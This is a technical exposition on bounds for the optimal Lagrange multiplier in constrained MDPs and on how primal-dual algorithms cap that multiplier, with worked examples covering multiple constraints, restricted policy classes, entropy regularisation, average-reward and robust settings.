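Errors arise when the margin and the numerator use different conventions. Dividing the discounted numerator 10 by the normalised margin 0.1 gives a bound of 100, which is valid but ten times larger than it needs to be. Dividing the normalised numerator 1 by the discounted margin 1 gives 1, which is below the true multiplier λ* = 2, so an algorithm that kept its multiplier below 1 could never reach λ*.

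### An arbitrary Slater policy or the largest margin?

Ding and colleagues state the bound for an arbitrary Slater policy. Jain and colleagues object that the margin of such a policy is typically unknown. They use the largest margin instead,

ζ = max over π of V_g(π) − b,

which an ordinary MDP solver can find. Their proof applies the reward-gap bound to the policy that attains this maximum and then replaces the numerator by 1/(1−γ).

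The implementation first searches for the policy with the highest estimated utility return. If that estimate is below b, it declares the problem infeasible. If the estimate is above b, it uses the difference as ζ. The estimate can be too high, which may make the bound too low. If the estimated return is within ε of the true one, subtracting ε from the difference gives a safe margin, as long as the result is positive.

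Jain and colleagues state that any strictly feasible policy gives a bound and that the policy with the largest margin gives the tightest one. The second claim is correct for the worst-case form but not always for the reward-gap form, because a policy chosen only for its utility may earn very little reward.

To see this, change the first example so that B has reward 0.5 instead of 0, and add an action M with reward 0 and utility 0.6. The threshold is 0.4 as before. The optimal policy again takes B with probability 0.8 and A otherwise, which now gives V* = 0.6 and λ* = 1. Both B and M are strictly feasible:

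| Slater policy | Reward return | Margin | Reward-gap bound | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Always M | 0 | 0.2 | 3 | 5 |

Switching from B to M halves the worst-case bound but triples the reward-gap bound. The switch gives up 0.5 units of reward for only 0.1 units of utility, five times as much reward per unit of utility as going from A to B. The bound from M averages this rate with the lower one between A and B, although only the lower rate matters at the threshold.

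The largest margin is still a sensible default when nothing is known about rewards. In normalised units, its reward-gap bound is at most 1/ζ, a guarantee that an arbitrary Slater policy with a tiny margin doesn't provide. An algorithm that has found the policy with the largest margin can also estimate that policy's reward return and subtract it from the bound's numerator.

In the 25-cell gridworld from Jain and colleagues' experiments, the numerator is well below its worst-case value. The discount factor is 0.9, so the worst case is 10. Only two cells give any reward or utility: one gives reward 1 and utility 0.1, the other reward 0.5 and utility 1. After visiting either one, the agent is sent to a cell with no reward or utility. It can thus earn reward on at most every other step, so V* is at most 1/(1 − 0.9²), about 5.3. In both rewarding cells the reward is at least half the utility, so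 the policy with the largest margin earns a reward of at least (b + ζ)/2. The numerator is therefore at most 5.3 − (b + ζ)/2, and 5.3 alone is little more than half the worst-case value.

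## Does the bound hold with several constraints, restricted policies or other objectives?

The lemma compares the dual function with the Lagrangian of one strictly feasible policy, and this step is valid in every setting in this section. Strong duality, which puts V* in the numerator of the bound, can fail. The multiplier is still bounded in that case, but the numerator has to be larger.

### Several constraints

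Suppose that there are m utilities g_1, …, g_m with thresholds b_1, …, b_m. Each constraint gets its own multiplier, and the Lagrangian becomes

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) + Σ_i λ_i (V_{g_i}(π) − b_i).

Strong duality holds as before, because each further constraint adds one linear inequality to the linear program. Let π̄ exceed every threshold b_i by at least ξ_i > 0. Then

V* = D(λ*) ≥ V_r(π̄) + Σ_i λ*_i ξ_i,

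and therefore

Σ_i λ*_i ξ_i ≤ V* − V_r(π̄).

All terms of the sum are nonnegative, so each of them is at most the reward gap. This gives a separate bound for every constraint, λ*_i ≤ (V* − V_r(π̄))/ξ_i. Replacing each ξ_i by the smallest margin gives a bound on the total instead:

Σ_i λ*_i ≤ (V* − V_r(π̄)) / min_i ξ_i.

Papers state the bound in different forms. *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (Ying, Ding and Lavaei, 2022) gives a separate bound for each multiplier. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* bounds the weighted sum of the multipliers in its proof but states only the separate bounds. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) uses the smallest margin to bound the sum of the multipliers, but its lemma states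 only the resulting bound on the largest multiplier.

Bounding each multiplier separately can overstate the total by a factor of m. Consider a single state, with returns multiplied by 1−γ. Action A earns reward 1 and no utility. Each of m other actions B_1, …, B_m earns no reward and one unit of the corresponding utility. All thresholds equal some b below 1/m. Moving probability from A to B_i gives up one unit of reward per unit of utility gained, so every λ*_i is 1 and the multipliers add up to m. The policy that picks each B_i with probability 1/m has reward return 0 and margin 1/m − b in every constraint. Since V* = 1 − mb, the reward gap divided by the margin is m, which is exact as a bound on the total but m times too large for each multiplier. With ten constraints, the separate bounds allow a total of 100 instead of the true 10. An algorithm that projects its multipliers onto the box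 given by the separate bounds therefore searches a much larger region than the lemma requires.

Buckley and colleagues also need the bound for a CMDP whose transition probabilities are estimated from samples. Let ζ be the smallest margin of a Slater policy in the true model. They raise all thresholds by Δ < ζ/2 and collect enough samples for the policy's estimated utility returns to be within ζ/2 − Δ of the true ones. In the estimated problem, the policy still has a margin of at least ζ − Δ − (ζ/2 − Δ) = ζ/2. With this halved margin, the bound on the total is 2(1+ω)/((1−γ)ζ), where ω is the size of a small random bonus that they add to the rewards.

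### One policy must be strict on every constraint

With several constraints, the natural counterpart of the policy with the largest margin is the one that maximises the smallest margin,

max over π of min_i (V_{g_i}(π) − b_i),

which Buckley and colleagues use. Finding it takes a linear program: maximise z over occupancy measures, subject to utility return i being at least b_i + z for every i. They note that the value is hard to estimate in practice. Any positive lower bound on it will do instead, but the number of samples in their guarantee grows as one over its square.

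Sometimes no known policy is strict on all m constraints, but for each constraint i there is a policy π_i that satisfies constraint i with margin ξ_i and also satisfies the others. A mixture policy can then pick one of these m policies uniformly at random at the start and follow it throughout. Its return i exceeds b_i by at least ξ_i/m, because π_i contributes ξ_i/m to the margin and the others contribute at least zero. The mixture is therefore a Slater policy with margins ξ_i/m.

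Equal weights are not always best. If two policies have margins of 0.1 and 0.4, equal weights give the mixture margins of 0.05 and 0.2. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 make both margins 0.08, and no other weights guarantee a larger minimum margin from these two figures.

The mixture is useful for satisfying the assumptions of a theorem that asks for a single Slater policy. For bounding the multipliers it is unnecessary. Putting π_i itself into the proof gives

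V* ≥ V_r(π_i) + Σ_j λ*_j (V_{g_j}(π_i) − b_j) ≥ V_r(π_i) + λ*_i ξ_i,

since the terms for the other constraints are nonnegative. Each λ*_i is thus at most (V* − V_r(π_i))/ξ_i, without the factor 1/m in the margin.

The argument breaks down if π_i violates another constraint, because the omitted terms can then be negative. Suppose that the agent has two actions in a single state. The first has reward 1 and utilities 1 and 0, the second has reward 0 and utilities 0 and 1, and both thresholds are 0.5. Always taking the first action clears the first threshold by 0.5, and always taking the second action clears the second by 0.5. But the only policy that satisfies both constraints takes each action half of the time, and it has no margin in either. The dual function is

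D(λ) = max(1 + λ_1, λ_2) − 0.5 (λ_1 + λ_2).

If λ_2 = 1 + λ_1, this equals V* = 0.5. Every pair (t, 1 + t) with t ≥ 0 is therefore optimal, so the set of optimal multipliers is unbounded. If both thresholds rise to 0.6, each constraint is still strictly feasible on its own, but no policy satisfies both.

The same difficulty arises with an equality constraint. If we write V_g(π) = b as the two inequalities V_g(π) ≥ b and −V_g(π) ≥ −b, no policy satisfies both strictly.

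### Restricted policy classes

An agent with a very large state space usually cannot represent every policy. Let C be the class of policies it can represent, and let D_C(λ) be the maximum of the Lagrangian over C, with minimiser λ*_C. If the Slater policy π̄ belongs to C, the version of the lemma without strong duality gives

λ*_C ≤ (D_C(λ*_C) − V_r(π̄)) / ξ ≤ (max over C of V_r − V_r(π̄)) / ξ,

where the second step uses D_C(λ*_C) ≤ D_C(0). Since no reward return exceeds 1/(1−γ), the worst-case bound 1/((1−γ)ξ) holds for every class that contains the Slater policy.

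The reward-gap bound is more delicate. Suppose that a robot passes two crossings in turn and can go on or turn back at each. Going on twice delivers a parcel and earns reward 1. Turning back at the first crossing saves the battery and earns utility 1. Turning back at the second earns nothing. The threshold is 1/2, and for simplicity there is no discounting. The crossings look identical, and the robot has no memory, so it must go on with the same probability p at both. Its returns are

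V_r = p² and V_g = 1 − p.

The constraint requires p ≤ 1/2, so the best reward return within the class is 1/4. The dual function is the maximum over p of p² + λ(1/2 − p). This expression is convex in p and is largest at p = 0 or p = 1, so

D_C(λ) = max(λ/2, 1 − λ/2).

The minimum is at λ*_C = 1, where D_C equals 1/2. The best value in the class is 1/4, so the duality gap is 1/4. Always turning back is a Slater policy with reward return 0 and margin 1/2. The bound equals the true multiplier, 1, with D_C(λ*_C) in the numerator, but would be only 1/2 with the best value in the class there instead.

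A different optimal value can replace D_C(λ*_C). Let V* be the optimum over all policies, as before, and λ* an optimal multiplier of the unrestricted problem. A maximum over C is never larger than the maximum over all policies, so

D_C(λ*_C) ≤ D_C(λ*) ≤ D(λ*) = V*.

It follows that

λ*_C ≤ (V* − V_r(π̄)) / ξ.

The reward-gap bound thus holds for a restricted class as long as V* is the optimal value of the unrestricted problem. A robot that can tell the crossings apart does best by going on with probability 1/2 at the first crossing and always going on at the second. This gives V* = 1/2, and the bound is again 1.

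The Slater policy must belong to the restricted class. Suppose the robot's controller allows only p ≥ 1/2. The unrestricted problem still has a policy with margin 1/2, but no policy in the class has a positive margin. The dual function becomes max(1/4, 1 − λ/2), and every λ ≥ 3/2 minimises it.

Some parametrisations exclude policies without changing the bound. Softmax policies with one parameter for each state and action give every action a positive probability, which excludes deterministic policies. Ying and colleagues point out that the closure of this class contains every stationary policy, and they show that a policy's return changes by at most a constant times the change in its action probabilities. Softmax policies therefore come arbitrarily close to any Slater policy in both reward and margin. The dual function, defined as a supremum over softmax policies, is the same as the one over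 all policies, so the bound is also the same.

Ding and colleagues also treat policy classes that cannot represent every policy, such as log-linear policies, whose parameters are weights on a limited number of features. They measure the reward shortfall against V* over all policies, and their guarantees contain an additional error for what the class cannot represent. This lets the analysis keep the multiplier of the unrestricted problem, to which the original lemma applies, so the restriction affects the error term and not the bound on λ*. In the crossing example the shortfall is large, because the best permitted p earns 1/4, compared with V* = 1/2.

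### Entropy regularisation

Many algorithms add a bonus for randomness to the reward, which encourages exploration and makes the best policy for each multiplier unique. The bonus is the discounted entropy

H(π) = E[ −Σ_t γ^t ln π(a_t | s_t) ],

which lies between 0 for a deterministic policy and ln n/(1−γ) for one that always picks uniformly among n actions. The regularised return is V_α(π) = V_r(π) + αH(π) with a weight α > 0. (Papers usually write τ for this weight.) The constraint does not change.

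Let V*_α be the highest regularised return of any policy that satisfies the constraint. The proof goes through with V_α in place of V_r, and the bound becomes

λ*_α ≤ (V*_α − V_α(π̄)) / ξ.

To compare this with the original bound, split V*_α into its reward and its entropy. The reward part is at most V*, since the regularised optimum satisfies the constraint, and the entropy is at most ln n/(1−γ). Hence

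λ*_α ≤ (V* − V_r(π̄)) / ξ + α (ln n/(1−γ) − H(π̄)) / ξ.

The second term comes from regularisation. It is largest when the Slater policy π̄ is deterministic and is zero when π̄ picks its actions uniformly. Taking the worst case of both terms gives (1 + α ln n)/((1−γ)ξ).

The extra term is necessary, as the first two-action example from the previous section shows. With the threshold at 0.4, the agent still has to take B, the action without reward, with probability 0.8. Entropy alone would favour an even split, so holding the probability at 0.8 now requires a higher price. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero at this probability gives λ*_α = 2(1 + α ln 4). With B as the Slater policy, the numbers are as follows:

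| Entropy weight α | λ*_α | Regularised reward-gap bound | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 2.28 | 2.50 | 10.7 |
| 0.5 | 3.39 | 4.50 | 13.5 |

The unregularised reward-gap bound of 2 is too small as soon as α is positive.

Ying and colleagues state the regularised bound with V*_α − V_α(π̄) in the numerator, while *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* uses a worst-case numerator and arrives at

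(2 + 2α ln n) / ((1−γ)ξ_i)

for each constraint i. This is correct but twice as large as it needs to be. The proof takes the regularised return to lie between 0 and (2 + 2α ln n)/(1−γ), although with rewards between 0 and 1 it never exceeds half of that upper limit. In the table's second row, the published formula would give 21.4 instead of 10.7.

The two papers also justify strong duality differently. Ying and colleagues assume it separately, whereas *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* derives it from the Slater condition. In a finite CMDP, the separate assumption is unnecessary. In terms of the occupancy measure, the entropy is

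H(π) = −Σ_{s,a} q(s, a) ln( q(s, a) / Σ_{a′} q(s, a′) ),

which is a concave function of q. The regularised problem is no longer a linear program, but it still maximises a concave function under linear constraints, so a Slater policy is enough for strong duality. Here the condition does more work than in the unregularised problem, where feasibility alone is sufficient.

Ying and colleagues also assume that every policy visits every state with at least some fixed discounted frequency. They use this assumption to prove that the gradient of the dual function does not change too abruptly. The bound on the multiplier does not depend on the assumption, and *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* proves a similar smoothness result without it.

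That paper also studies regularisation of the multipliers themselves, by adding (μ/2)‖λ‖² to the dual function. This cannot push them beyond the bound. At the new minimiser λ_μ, the regularised dual function is no larger than at λ = 0, where the added term vanishes. Writing D_α for the entropy-regularised dual function and dropping the nonnegative penalty at λ_μ gives

V_α(π̄) + Σ_i (λ_μ)_i ξ_i ≤ D_α(λ_μ) ≤ D_α(0),

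so the weighted sum of the multipliers is at most D_α(0) − V_α(π̄). The worst-case bound therefore remains valid for any μ > 0.

### Average reward

In a task that continues indefinitely, discounting may be inappropriate. The average-reward formulation replaces each return with its long-run average per step, J_r(π) and J_g(π), which lie between 0 and 1 and may depend on the starting state. The Slater policy must satisfy J_g(π̄) ≥ b + ξ. If strong duality holds, the usual proof gives

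λ* ≤ (J* − J_r(π̄)) / ξ ≤ 1/ξ,

where J* is the supremum of J_r over the policies that satisfy the constraint.

Whether strong duality holds depends on how the states connect. In a unichain MDP, every stationary policy eventually settles into a single recurring set of states. The long-run state-action frequencies then form a polytope, and linear-programming duality applies. In a weakly communicating MDP, only some stationary policy must have a single recurring set, and every state outside that set is transient under all stationary policies. This case is harder because the frequencies attainable by stationary policies need not form a convex set. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) extends strong duality to it.

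A two-state example shows that stationary policies may approach the optimum without attaining it. In either state the agent can stay or switch. Staying on the left earns reward 1, staying on the right earns utility 1, and switching earns nothing. The agent starts on the left, and the constraint is J_g ≥ 1/2. Ideally, it would spend half its time staying on the left and half staying on the right, losing none to switching. But a stationary policy that keeps visiting both states must switch with positive probability in each, so J_r + J_g is below 1. By switching ever more rarely, the agent can satisfy the constraint and bring J_r arbitrarily close to 1/2, but never to 1/2 itself. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* notes that a weakly communicating CMDP need not have an optimal stationary policy, and assumes that one exists. The lemma does not need this assumption,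 because J* can be a supremum.

Yu and colleagues prove that the set of attainable frequencies lies within the polytope P of all frequencies that satisfy the flow constraints, and that it contains the relative interior of P and all of its corners. Only some boundary points are missing, such as the ideal division of time in the example. Interior points come arbitrarily close to the missing ones, so the constrained problem has the same optimal value as the linear program over P. The dual function is also the same, because for a fixed multiplier the Lagrangian is linear in the frequencies and reaches its maximum over P at a corner, which is attainable. Strong duality for the linear program therefore carries over to the CMDP.

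Their theorem requires only that some policy satisfies the constraint. The Slater condition is used later to bound the multiplier for a learning algorithm, which needs the margin but not the Slater policy. In the two-state example, the dual function is D(λ) = max(1, λ) − λ/2, which is minimized at λ* = 1. The policy that moves right and stays there has average reward 0 and margin 1/2, so the reward-gap bound is (1/2)/(1/2) = 1. If the threshold is raised to 1, the constraint can hold only with equality. The dual function becomes max(1 − λ, 0), whose minimum equals the optimal value of 0, so strong duality still holds. But every λ ≥ 1 attains this minimum, so the set of optimal multipliers is unbounded.

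For multichain MDPs, in which a policy can have several recurring sets and the states need not communicate, Yu and colleagues leave strong duality over stationary policies open. A small change to the example shows that it can fail. Return the threshold to 1/2 and remove the switch from right to left. If the agent never leaves the left-hand state, its averages are J_r = 1 and J_g = 0. If it leaves with any positive probability, it eventually ends up on the right for good, and its averages are J_r = 0 and J_g = 1. These are the only two possibilities for a stationary policy, so the best feasible value is J* = 0. The dual function is

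D(λ) = max(1 − λ/2, λ/2),

with minimum 1/2 at λ* = 1. The policy that leaves is a Slater policy with margin 1/2 and reward average 0. Putting J* in the numerator would give a bound of zero, although the only optimal multiplier is 1. The version without strong duality has the highest unconstrained average in the numerator and gives (1 − 0)/(1/2) = 2. More generally, 1/ξ is a valid worst-case bound for multichain problems too.

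### Worst case over several transition models

A robust CMDP guards against uncertainty about the transition probabilities. Instead of one model there is a set of possible models, and both returns take their lowest value over the set:

V_r^rob(π) = min over P of V_r(π, P)

V_g^rob(π) = min over P of V_g(π, P).

The constraint V_g^rob(π) ≥ b amounts to one constraint for every model, so a Slater policy must exceed b by at least ξ in all of them. As with several constraints, a large margin in one model cannot make up for a violation in another.

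With L(π, λ) = V_r^rob(π) + λ(V_g^rob(π) − b), the comparison step gives D(λ) ≥ V_r^rob(π̄) + λξ. Hence

λ* ≤ (D(λ*) − V_r^rob(π̄)) / ξ ≤ (max over π of V_r^rob(π) − V_r^rob(π̄)) / ξ,

and the worst-case bound 1/((1−γ)ξ) remains valid. Some formulations instead choose the single model that minimises the whole Lagrangian, V_r(π, P) + λ(V_g(π, P) − b). This minimum is at least as large as the sum of the separate minima, and the two agree at λ = 0, so the last bound covers that formulation as well.

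Strong duality does not always hold when there are several transition models. Any mixture of policies has the same occupancy measure as some memoryless policy under a single model, but a memoryless policy that matches the mixture's occupancy measure in one model may not match it in another.

The robot with two crossings illustrates this. It can now tell the crossings apart, but it does not know which one comes first. In one model the northern crossing comes first, and in the other the southern one does. The rewards and utilities depend on where the trip ends, as before. A memoryless policy goes on with probability p at the northern crossing and q at the southern one. In both models, the probability of delivering the parcel is pq. The utility return is 1 − p in the first model and 1 − q in the second, so

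V_r^rob = pq and V_g^rob = 1 − max(p, q).

The policy p = 0, q = 1 exceeds the threshold of 1/2 in the first model, but its utility return in the second is 0. The robust constraint requires both probabilities to be at most 1/2, and the best reward return is 1/4. Raising the smaller probability to match the larger never lowers the Lagrangian, so we can compute the dual function with p = q. The calculation is then the same as for identical crossings and gives λ* = 1, a dual value of 1/2 and a duality gap of 1/4. The reward-gap bound computed from the robust optimum is again 1/2, which is only half of λ*.

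The duality gap closes if the robot can toss a coin before it sets out and remember the result, provided the model is fixed without knowledge of the coin. For each model, the return of a mixture is linear in the mixing probabilities. The minimum over models is therefore concave in them, and a Slater policy again guarantees strong duality. In the example, the robot goes on at both crossings on heads and turns back at the first one it meets on tails. Both returns are then 1/2 in either model, and the reward-gap bound equals the true multiplier, which is 1.

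## How do algorithms choose the interval for the multiplier?

Because λ* is unknown at the start, a primal-dual algorithm sets the multiplier to an initial value, usually zero, then raises it when the current policy misses the threshold and lowers it when the policy exceeds the threshold. Many of these algorithms keep the multiplier in an interval [0, U], usually with U set to twice the worst-case bound. If U is smaller than λ*, the algorithm settles on a policy that violates the constraint.

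### One round of the algorithm

Natural policy gradient primal-dual (NPG-PD), the method of Ding and colleagues, maintains a softmax policy π_t and a multiplier λ_t. Each round begins by evaluating the policy. Let Q_r(s, a) be the expected discounted reward if the agent takes action a in state s and follows π_t afterwards, and let V_r(s) be the expected reward if it follows π_t from the start. The difference is the advantage of the action,

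A_r(s, a) = Q_r(s, a) − V_r(s).

The advantage for utility, A_g(s, a), has the same definition with g in place of r. The algorithm combines the two at the current price, A(s, a) = A_r(s, a) + λ_t A_g(s, a), and then updates the policy and the multiplier:

π_{t+1}(a | s) = π_t(a | s) · exp( η₁ A(s, a) / (1−γ) ) / Z(s)

λ_{t+1} = projection onto [0, U] of λ_t − η₂ (V_g(π_t) − b).

Here η₁ and η₂ are step sizes, and Z(s) makes the probabilities in state s add up to one. The projection sets negative numbers to 0 and numbers above U to U.

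The policy update is a natural gradient step on the softmax parameters. It adds η₁A(s, a)/(1−γ) to the parameter of each state-action pair. An ordinary gradient step would also multiply this amount by how often the policy visits the state and takes the action, so the parameters of rarely tried actions would change slowly. The natural gradient cancels those weights by multiplying the gradient by the (pseudo-)inverse of the Fisher information matrix. Jain and colleagues write the same kind of update with Q-values in place of advantages. This gives the same policy for the same overall step size, because V_r(s) and V_g(s) do not depend on the action and cancel in the normalization by Z(s).

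The two-action example shows the updates at work. Action A has reward 1 and utility 0, action B has reward 0 and utility 0.5, the threshold is 0.4, and λ* = 2. Returns are again multiplied by 1−γ. B's combined advantage exceeds A's by 0.5λ − 1, so with p as the probability of B, the policy update multiplies the odds p/(1−p) by

exp( c (0.5λ − 1) ), where c = η₁/(1−γ).

The probability of action B rises when the multiplier is above 2 and falls when it is below 2. Suppose that c = 2, the multiplier has a step size of 5 and a cap of U = 3, and the algorithm starts with λ₀ = 0 and probability 1/2 on each of the two actions.

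In round 0, the utility return is 0.25, which is 0.15 short of the threshold, so the multiplier rises to 5 · 0.15 = 0.75. Since the policy update still uses λ₀ = 0, the odds of B fall from 1 to e⁻², about 0.135. The next rounds follow in the same way:

| Round | Multiplier | Probability of B | V_g | Next multiplier before projection | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
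| 1 | 0.75 | 0.119 | 0.060 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| 2 | 2.45 | 0.037 | 0.019 | 4.36 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.057 | 0.029 | 4.86 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.900 | 0.450 | 2.75 | 2.75 |

The multiplier hits the cap at the end of round 2 and stays there while the odds of B grow by a factor of e per round. In round 8 the policy exceeds the threshold for the first time, and the multiplier starts to fall. The step size of 5 is deliberately large so that the multiplier reaches the cap quickly. The convergence theorem for NPG-PD uses a step size of 2/√T in these units for a run of T rounds, which is 0.2 for 100 rounds.

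Other algorithms change parts of the round but keep the projection. Buckley and colleagues solve the MDP exactly for the current multiplier instead of taking one policy step. When the transition probabilities are unknown, the algorithm must replace V_g(π_t) with an estimate. OPDOP, the episodic algorithm of Ding and colleagues, uses an optimistic estimate, adding a bonus for state-action pairs the agent has rarely tried. If the estimate is too high, the multiplier rises more slowly than it would with the true violation.

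### The cap as a penalty

The policy update is an ascent step on the Lagrangian, and the multiplier update is a descent step restricted to [0, U]. Together they look for a policy that maximises

min over λ in [0, U] of L(π, λ).

For a fixed policy, the Lagrangian is a line in λ with slope V_g(π) − b. If the policy satisfies the constraint, the slope is not negative and the minimum is V_r(π), at λ = 0. If the policy violates the constraint, the line falls and the minimum is at λ = U. Both cases fit into one formula:

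min over λ in [0, U] of L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − U · max(0, b − V_g(π)).

Without a cap, the line for a violating policy would fall to minus infinity, which is how the Lagrangian expresses a hard constraint. With a cap, the agent's penalty is instead U for each unit by which its utility return falls short. The right-hand side is the penalised return, F_U(π).

A large enough penalty has the same solutions as the hard constraint. By strong duality, every policy satisfies V_r(π) + λ*(V_g(π) − b) ≤ V*. For a policy with a shortfall s = b − V_g(π) > 0, this means V_r(π) ≤ V* + λ*s, and subtracting the penalty Us gives

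F_U(π) ≤ V* − (U − λ*) s.

If U is greater than λ*, the penalised return of every policy that violates the constraint is therefore below V*. The penalty is zero for policies that satisfy the constraint, and the best of them reach V*. So the policies with the highest penalised return are exactly the solutions of the constrained problem.

The argument works with any optimal multiplier, so U only has to exceed the smallest one. For example, when the delivery robot's threshold is 2, the long round already satisfies the constraint and 0 is an optimal multiplier, so any positive U works.

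Now suppose that U is below the smallest optimal multiplier. Because both returns are linear in the occupancy measure, we can exchange the maximum and the minimum:

max over π of F_U(π) = min over λ in [0, U] of D(λ).

No multiplier in [0, U] is optimal, so D is greater than V* on the whole interval, and the highest penalised return is also greater than V*. No policy that satisfies the constraint can reach that return, so every solution of the penalised problem violates the constraint.

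The remaining case is a cap exactly equal to the smallest optimal multiplier. Liu and colleagues observe that restricting the multiplier to their interval leaves the saddle-point value unchanged. This still holds here because the interval contains an optimal multiplier, but the set of solutions can change. In a finite CMDP whose smallest optimal multiplier is positive, some constraint-violating policy has a penalised return of exactly V*, so the penalty cannot distinguish it from a true solution.

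### A cap that is too small

In the two-action example, a policy that takes B with probability p ≤ 0.8 has a shortfall of 0.4 − 0.5p. Its penalised return is

F_U = 1 − p − U (0.4 − 0.5p) = (1 − 0.4U) + (0.5U − 1) p.

For p > 0.8 there is no penalty, and the return is 1 − p, which is below 0.2. The sign of 0.5U − 1 decides which policy is best:

| Cap U | Penalised return of always A | Penalised return at p = 0.8 | Best policies | Shortfall |
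|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Always A | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Every p from 0 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.4 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.2 | p = 0.8 | 0 |

With U = 1, always playing A incurs a penalty of 0.4, while meeting the threshold reduces the reward by 0.8, so the best response is to always play A and ignore the constraint. With this cap, the updates from the previous example raise the multiplier to 1, where it stays. The odds of B then shrink by a factor of e in every round, and the shortfall approaches 0.4. More rounds, smaller steps or better estimates would not help, because the algorithm is solving the penalised problem correctly.

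With U = 2, the cap equals λ* and the penalty exactly offsets the reward gained by violating the constraint. The policy with p = 0.8 solves the constrained problem, but always playing A has the same penalised return even though it misses the threshold by 0.4. The cap must therefore be strictly larger than λ*.

A cap slightly too small can be as bad as one far too small. With U = 1.99, the best response is still to always play A, as it would be with no constraint. The shortfall jumps because, in a finite CMDP, the best reward return is a piecewise linear function of the threshold, and the solution of the penalised problem moves from one corner to another.

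Mixing units can make the cap too small. In this example, it gave the earlier bound of 1. Setting the cap to 1 leads to the failure in the table's first row, and doubling it to 2 leads to the tie in the second.

Another way to set the cap too low is to overestimate the margin. When A has utility 0.39 instead of 0, λ* is about 9.1 and the margin of B is 0.1. Setting the cap to twice the worst-case bound gives 20, which is safely above λ*. But if the margin is estimated as 0.25, the same rule gives a cap of 8, which is below λ*.

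A multiplier that stays at the cap while the policy keeps violating the constraint is a warning sign. It is not conclusive early in training, because in the run with U = 3 the multiplier also stayed at the cap for several rounds before the policy adjusted.

### Why the cap is usually twice the bound

An algorithm that stops after finitely many rounds finds only an approximate solution. Suppose that the penalised return of its policy is within δ of V*. The inequality F_U(π) ≤ V* − (U − λ*)s then limits the shortfall:

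s ≤ δ / (U − λ*).

The further the cap is above λ*, the less constraint violation an error of δ allows. In the two-action example with δ = 0.01, a cap of 2.1 allows a shortfall of 0.1, a quarter of the threshold, while a cap of 4 allows only 0.005.

Since λ* is at most 1/((1−γ)ξ), the cap U = 2/((1−γ)ξ) is at least 2λ* in every problem with margin ξ, so algorithms can set it without knowing λ*. Then U − λ* is at least U/2, and the shortfall is at most 2δ/U. Ding and colleagues prove this bound on the shortfall as a separate lemma for any penalty weight of at least 2λ*.

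Capping the multiplier at the worst-case bound leaves enough room above λ* in many problems, but not all. In the earlier construction, where λ* is about 91 and the worst-case bound is 100, a cap of 100 leaves a distance of about 9, whereas a cap of 200 leaves about 109. In the limiting case where the bound is exact, a cap equal to it can leave no room.

Any fixed factor above 1, not only 2, would leave some room between the cap and λ*. Hong and Tewari instead add a constant, and their cap of 1 + 1/ξ is at least 1 above λ* for any margin. Doubling also tolerates some error in the estimated margin. In the worst case λ* equals 1/ξ in normalised units, and a cap of 2 divided by the estimated margin stays above it as long as the estimate is less than twice the true margin. The estimate of 0.25 for a margin of 0.1 exceeded this limit.

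A larger cap on the multiplier leaves more room above its optimal value, but it also increases the values the algorithm has to learn. The convergence bounds determine which effect dominates.

### Caps in published algorithms

Two of the algorithms below, one by Liu and colleagues and one by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), are for low-rank CMDPs, whose transition probabilities depend on a small number of features that the agent has to learn. The second paper, *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, scales rewards and utilities so that each discounted total is at most 1. In the table, ξ is the margin of a given Slater policy and ζ is the largest margin that any policy has. With several constraints, ζ is the largest value, over all policies, of a policy's smallest margin.

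| Source | Returns | Limit on the multiplier | Reason for its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, NPG-PD | Discounted | 2/((1−γ)ξ) | At least 2λ* |
| Ding and colleagues, OPDOP | Sums over H steps | 2H/ξ | At least 2λ* |
| Liu and colleagues | Sums over H steps | 2H/ξ | At least 2λ* |
| Zhou and colleagues | Discounted, scaled to at most 1 | 2/ξ | Twice the bound 1/ξ |
| Jain and colleagues | Discounted | 2/((1−γ)ζ) | Greater than λ* |
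| Chen and colleagues | Discounted costs times 1−γ, several constraints | ‖λ‖ ≤ M + r | M bounds ‖λ*‖, and r > 0 is the room above it |
| Buckley and colleagues | Discounted, several constraints | 4(1+ω)/((1−γ)ζ) for each λ_i | Twice the bound for the estimated model |

The first five rows give the same formula, twice the worst-case bound, in different units. For the two-action example, the cap is 20 in all five, ten times the true multiplier.

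The factor of 4 in the last row is the product of two factors of 2. One comes from the halved margin in Buckley and colleagues' estimated model, and the other leaves room above λ*. As before, ω is the size of their random reward bonus.

The projection also has a use specific to their proof. After projecting, the algorithm rounds each multiplier to the nearest point of a grid between 0 and U. Because U is finite, only finitely many multipliers can occur, and each defines one ordinary MDP. The proof can then control the estimation error for all these MDPs at once.

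Chen and colleagues give a more general reason for projecting. The combined Q-values are linear in the multipliers, so they can be arbitrarily large if the multipliers can. Their convergence theorem assumes a common bound on these values and on the gradient of the Lagrangian with respect to the multipliers. Projection makes this assumption reasonable, and the assumption holds automatically when the costs are bounded. Chen and colleagues derive M from a Slater policy but note that an application's structure often yields a smaller value.

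In some algorithms, the cap U also determines the step sizes. The gradient version of Jain and colleagues' method uses a multiplier step proportional to U. Its policy step is proportional to 1/(1+U) because the combined Q-values can reach (1+U)/(1−γ). An unnecessarily large cap slows down the policy updates and speeds up the multiplier updates. The coin-betting version of the method has no step sizes to tune but still divides the advantages by (1+U)/(1−γ).

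### The shape of the region with several constraints

With m constraints, the multiplier is a vector, so the algorithm needs a region instead of an interval. Buckley and colleagues use the box [0, U]^m, so the projection clips each component separately. Chen and colleagues use the nonnegative vectors of Euclidean length at most R = M + r. Their projection sets negative components to zero and then, if the vector is still longer than R, scales it down to length R.

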